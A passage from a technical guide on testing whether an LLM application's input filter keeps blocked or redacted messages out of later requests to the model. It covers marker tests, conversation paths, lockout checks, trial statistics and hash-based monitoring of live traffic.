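2. sends a message with the marker and confirms that the input filter blocked it;
3. sends an ordinary follow-up in the same chat;
4. searches the request that goes to the model on that second turn.

In the Python version below, `start_chat` stands for the application's own code, and `recorder` stands for a tool that saves every request sent to the main model.

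```python
import secrets

marker = "heron" + secrets.token_hex(4)
chat = start_chat()

first = chat.send(f"My locker word is {marker}.")
assert first.blocked_by_input_filter
assert recorder.requests == []   # omit if the filter runs beside the model

recorder.requests.clear()
second = chat.send("What time do you close on Friday?")
assert second.answered
assert len(recorder.requests) > 0
assert all(marker not in body for body in recorder.requests)
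```

The filter's rule should match "heron" followed by eight hexadecimal digits, so that each run can use a new marker. If runs reused a marker, a copy left in long-term memory by one test could make a later one fail. The marker should contain only plain letters and digits, because software may encode spaces, accents and punctuation differently in the request, and a simple search would then miss the marker. If the filter is a classifier that can't learn a new word, the reviewer can put the marker in a message it already blocks, such as an off-topic question, and search for the marker as before.

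Confirming that the filter blocks the first message catches several setup mistakes. According to AWS, changes to a filter's working draft don't affect an application until the developer creates a new version and the application uses it. A reviewer who added the marker rule only to the draft would see the first message go through. With OpenAI's Guardrails library, the reviewer should turn on strict mode (`raise_guardrail_errors=True`) so that a broken filter raises an error during the test.

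The error code alone may not show which filter acted. Redpanda's gateway returns the same code to an agent for a blocked input, a withheld answer and an anonymized answer. The model could therefore receive the marker and repeat it, and if the output filter then blocked the answer, the reviewer might credit the input filter. The empty list of requests after the first turn rules this out.

### Why the request is better evidence than the answer

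A model that receives the marker has no reason to mention it when the user asks about closing times. Even a direct question does not reliably reveal it. In the experiment by Saleh and colleagues, a tester who read only the answers would have missed about a third of the exposures. An answer that contains the marker does prove that the model received it, because the model has only about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing eight random hexadecimal digits.

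One way to record the request is to replace the model with a small server that saves each request and returns an answer scripted by the reviewer. This works with OpenAI's Guardrails library, which accepts any server that follows OpenAI's interface. OpenAI's own example uses the address of a program on the developer's computer. The test incurs no model fees. If the filter runs alongside the model, the scripted answer to the first message can repeat the marker to test whether the application also strips copies from the model's answers.

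The `callModelInputFilter` hook in OpenAI's JavaScript Agents SDK can also record the request, and developers can set it for a single run or for all runs. However, a reviewer who sets it for one run may replace the application's own function, which might be removing old messages. Recording the request as it leaves the server is therefore safer.

NVIDIA's *Input Rails* shows how to print the exact prompt of every model call in NeMo Guardrails. In its example, the filter is itself a model call, so the summary lists one call when the filter blocks a message and two, the check and the answer, when it allows one. The marker will appear in the checking call even if everything works, so the reviewer has to search the checking calls and the answering calls separately.

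When the rejected content is private data, the checking call can expose it too. NVIDIA's example configures only one model, hosted by OpenAI, and apparently uses it both to check messages and to answer them. The policy in the checking prompt forbids sharing personal information, but OpenAI still receives any message that breaks this rule, because its model does the checking. A bank that wants to keep card numbers from an outside provider needs a filter that runs on its own servers, and its test should search every outgoing request for them.

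When the provider holds the history, the application's request won't contain the old messages. If the provider can list the conversation's contents, the reviewer can search that list for the marker. For OpenAI's chains of linked responses, the reviewer can also check the number of input tokens, because OpenAI counts the earlier messages in the chain as input. The reviewer could add about a thousand words of harmless text to the marker message, then compare the follow-up's input tokens with those of a conversation that never contained that message. A difference of more than a thousand tokens would be strong evidence that the message was replayed.

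### Paths to cover

One successful run of the basic test covers only one route through the application. The table lists the other routes and what to add to the test for each.

| Path | What to add to the test | Where the marker may turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming and non-streaming | Run the test in both modes | Input saved before the stream ended |
| Filter before and beside the model | Run the test with each setting in use | Answers and tool calls from the blocked turn |
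| Retry | Make the filter crash once, then block | A copy saved by the first attempt |
| Edit | Change the blocked message to a harmless one | The earlier version of the message |
| Resume | Close the chat and reopen it before the follow-up | An older saved state |
| Summary | Continue until the application summarizes the chat | The summary |
| Memory | Send the follow-up in a new chat as the same user | The system prompt |
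| Tool result | Have a tool return the marker | The tool message |
| Handoff | Ask for something that another agent handles | The second agent's request |

In the retry case, OpenAI's sample code responds to a crashed input filter by starting a new run with the original input and a second filter. If the application uses a session store, the first run may already have saved the message, and removing the second run's copy would leave the first copy in place. The reviewer should therefore search for any occurrence of the marker, as the code above does.

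In a handoff, the new agent receives the accumulated conversation. The Agents SDK doesn't repeat its input checks after a handoff or on a resumed run, so in both cases a marker still in the history will reach the model unchecked.

AWS describes a design for Strands Agents that separately checks user messages, the arguments a model passes to a tool, and the tool's results. Each check needs its own marker test, because a working check on user messages doesn't show that the other two work.

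A model that writes a summary or a memory may drop the marker and keep the rest of the blocked message. For example, "The user told the assistant their locker word" repeats part of the blocked message without the marker. The reviewer should therefore also search summaries and memories for "locker" and read them in full.

The application may have routes that aren't in the table, and the code is the best place to find them. *ADR-087*, a design record for an AI extension to the website system TYPO3, lists four functions that send messages to a model: `chat()`, `complete()`, `chatWithTools()` and `streamChat()`. Each has a branch for when the developer names the provider directly instead of using a stored configuration. That makes eight routes to test in one extension, and according to the record, the filter covers all of them.

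TYPO3's *ADR-089* adds two details that could mislead a tester. First, when an answer streams, the extension checks the system prompt only once something starts reading the stream. A filter that blocked a request because of its system prompt would raise its error on the first read, so a test that never read the answer would record no block. The extension's own filter only redacts, so this doesn't affect it yet. Second, the extension leaves `embed()` unchecked, because this function turns text into numbers for searching and redaction would distort them. If an outside company does the conversion, it receives the original text, so a reviewer looking for private data should record those requests as well.

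### Redacted values

To test redaction, the reviewer sends an invented email address such as `heron5e0c91ab@example.com` and searches for it in the requests of both turns. The placeholder should replace it in the first request and in the second request's copy of that message. Searching for only the part before the @ sign finds the address even if software has changed the sign to `%40`.

The second turn is the most important one to test. In NeMo Guardrails, a filter can change the user's message, and NVIDIA says the later steps of the same turn use the changed version. But the application supplies the message list, and its own copy may still contain the original. The reviewer should therefore let the application build the second request instead of writing it by hand.

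The test should also put the address in a tool result. A filter can find a private value there and log the redaction, but write the placeholder into a field that the model never receives. The log would look correct, but the request would still contain the original value.

### Testing for lockout

To test for lockout, the reviewer sends several harmless requests in the same conversation after the block, and sends the same requests in the same order in new control sessions. The controls show whether the filter blocks the requests on their own. A marker rule could hardly do so, but a classifier might flag a harmless question about a nosebleed in any conversation.

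The control sessions should differ from the test sessions only in the marker. In the "Violation State" study, the control sessions also lacked the photograph. A control could open with "My locker word is a secret." If the application sends the model only the last ten messages, the reviewer should send more than ten harmless requests to find out whether the lockout ends once the marker is no longer among them.

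This test needs few sessions if the lockout is complete. Suppose the filter blocks the harmless requests in all five test sessions and in none of the five controls. If the marker made no difference, the chance that the five affected sessions would be exactly the five with the marker is

$$1 \Big/ \binom{10}{5} = \frac{1}{252} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The calculation counts sessions, because requests within one session aren't independent. Detecting a partial lockout, which affects only some kinds of request, takes more sessions and more varied requests.

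If the application offers a way to recover from a block, such as a button that removes the flagged message, the reviewer should use it and then repeat both tests. The harmless requests should now go through and should not contain the marker.

### Results expected from four designs

The two tests together distinguish most designs. The table assumes that the filter finishes before the model starts and always recognizes the marker.

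| Design | Follow-up | Marker in the request to the model | Later harmless turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-message check, text kept | Answered | Yes | Answered, with the marker sent each time |
| Whole-history check, text kept | Blocked | No request | Blocked |
| Newest-message check, text stripped | Answered | No | Answered |
| Whole-history check, text stripped | Answered | No | Answered |

The code also requires an answer to the follow-up. If it only searched for the marker, the second design would pass, because no request goes to the model.

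The last two designs give identical results as long as stripping works. To tell them apart, the reviewer can write the marker directly into the session store of a test conversation, as another system might do by mistake, and then send the follow-up. A newest-message check will let the marker reach the model, while a whole-history check will block the request. The reviewer can also quickly test whether a whole-history check reads every role by planting the marker in an assistant message, then in a tool result, and then in the system prompt.

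A design that matches none of the rows usually has a fault in one path. For instance, if the follow-up goes through but a later turn fails, the application may be checking the whole history only after tool use, as the earlier copy of the Strands Agents code would have done.

### Multi-turn tests that developers have published

A few published tests cover filters with longer conversations, but they mostly check what the filter receives or decides. OpenAI's Guardrails library can evaluate filters on a file of test cases, each with a text and the verdict expected from each filter. For its check on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), the test case contains a whole conversation with function calls. This can measure the filter's accuracy on conversation histories, but not what an application would have saved, because the file supplies the history.

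The code change *Agent parse conversation history* includes a unit test, "passes the latest user message text to guardrails for conversation inputs", for the `GuardrailAgent` class. Because the test is about the newest message, an application could pass it and still replay a blocked message. For Drupal's filters, abhisekmazumdar listed tests of multi-turn conversations as remaining work.

The Llama Stack change *fix tests* comes closer to what a replay test needs. Llama Stack is Meta's software for building AI applications, and the change stores recordings of the requests that its tests make, including one that a guardrail test sends to the safety classifier. The change adds more than 31,000 lines, too many to check by eye, but a program could search such files for a marker in seconds. For a replay test, the recordings would also have to include requests to the main model.

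A faulty test can also pass while the bug remains. In Strands Agents, the library overwrote the memory note at the end of the list, and giulio-leone's proposed fix came with a test meant to reproduce this bug. According to the review, however, the test put the note in the list and then sent another user message. The user's message was then last, so the old code would apparently have overwritten the right message and passed too. The body of an existing test had also ended up inside the new one, so it no longer ran separately.

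Running every test once against a version of the system that should fail shows whether the test can detect a failure. For the marker test, the reviewer can turn off stripping or plant the marker in the history, then check that the test reports the marker. If it doesn't, the recorder is probably missing some of the requests.

The test should also compare the whole message list with the expected one, as the reviewer of that change asked. According to Strands Agents, its TypeScript version replaces a blocked message with "[User input redacted.]" by default, so the list should contain that placeholder in the blocked message's position and nowhere else.

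### What repetition proves

If the marker never reaches the model in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate of replay is the rate *p* at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5 percent:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 trials this gives 2.95 percent, so an application with 10,000 blocked conversations a month could have almost 300 replays. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 2,995. A trial counts only if the filter blocked the first message, because otherwise it doesn't test what happens after a block.

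The limit applies only to the path tested, so a hundred clean trials without streaming provide no evidence about streaming. If the reviewer spreads 100 trials evenly over ten paths, each path gets ten, and the upper limit for each is about 26 percent.

Repetition also helps only when something varies between trials. If the code always saves the message before the check, the first trial will show it, and if it never does, the next 99 trials add little. Timing can vary, because a filter that runs beside the model may finish before or after the application saves the turn, depending on how busy the servers are. A replay that happens in 1 percent of trials has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100. It is more efficient to delay the filter by a few seconds, so that the application saves the turn first every time, and run only a handful of trials.

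### Watching live traffic

Even a thorough test covers only the version tested. An operator can run the marker test every day from a test account on the live application. The operator can also search real requests for rejected content without storing that content in readable form.

When the filter blocks a message *x*, the application stores

$$\text{HMAC}(k,\ \text{norm}(x))$$

with the user's identifier, where *k* is a secret key and norm puts the text in lower case and removes extra spaces. Just before each model call, it computes the same hash for every message in the request and compares the results with the stored ones. LiteLLM's fingerprints work the other way round, since they record text that has passed. The comparison should cover all of the user's chats, because memory can carry text from one to another, and the hashes should last as long as any copy that might return.

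The alert should include the position of the matching message. A match in an old message means a replay, while a match in the newest one more likely means that the user sent the same text again and an inconsistent filter allowed it. The alert should not include the text itself, because that would copy the rejected content into an ordinary log.

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies of whole messages, because changing a single word produces a completely different hash. If a summary turns "Who's the best basketball player in the history?" into "The user asked which basketball player was the greatest," the hashes won't match. The comparison also misses a blocked message quoted inside a longer one.

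Hashing every run of eight consecutive words would catch many of the partial copies. A blocked message of 30 words has 23 such runs, and a match on any of them would raise an alert. Common phrases would cause some false alerts, and a message of fewer than eight words would still need its own hash. For private data, hashing the value itself works better. The bank can find every 16-digit number in an outgoing request, remove the spaces and hyphens, and compare its hash with those of the rejected numbers, whatever the surrounding words are.

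These hashes won't catch a paraphrase, but a classifier might. Strands Agents gives sample code for a notify-only mode, in which Bedrock's filter checks each new message and reports what it would have blocked without stopping anything. An operator could adapt this code to check the full history of a small share of live requests without causing a lockout. The sample prints the first 100 characters of any text it flags, so the operator should have it record the message's identifier instead.
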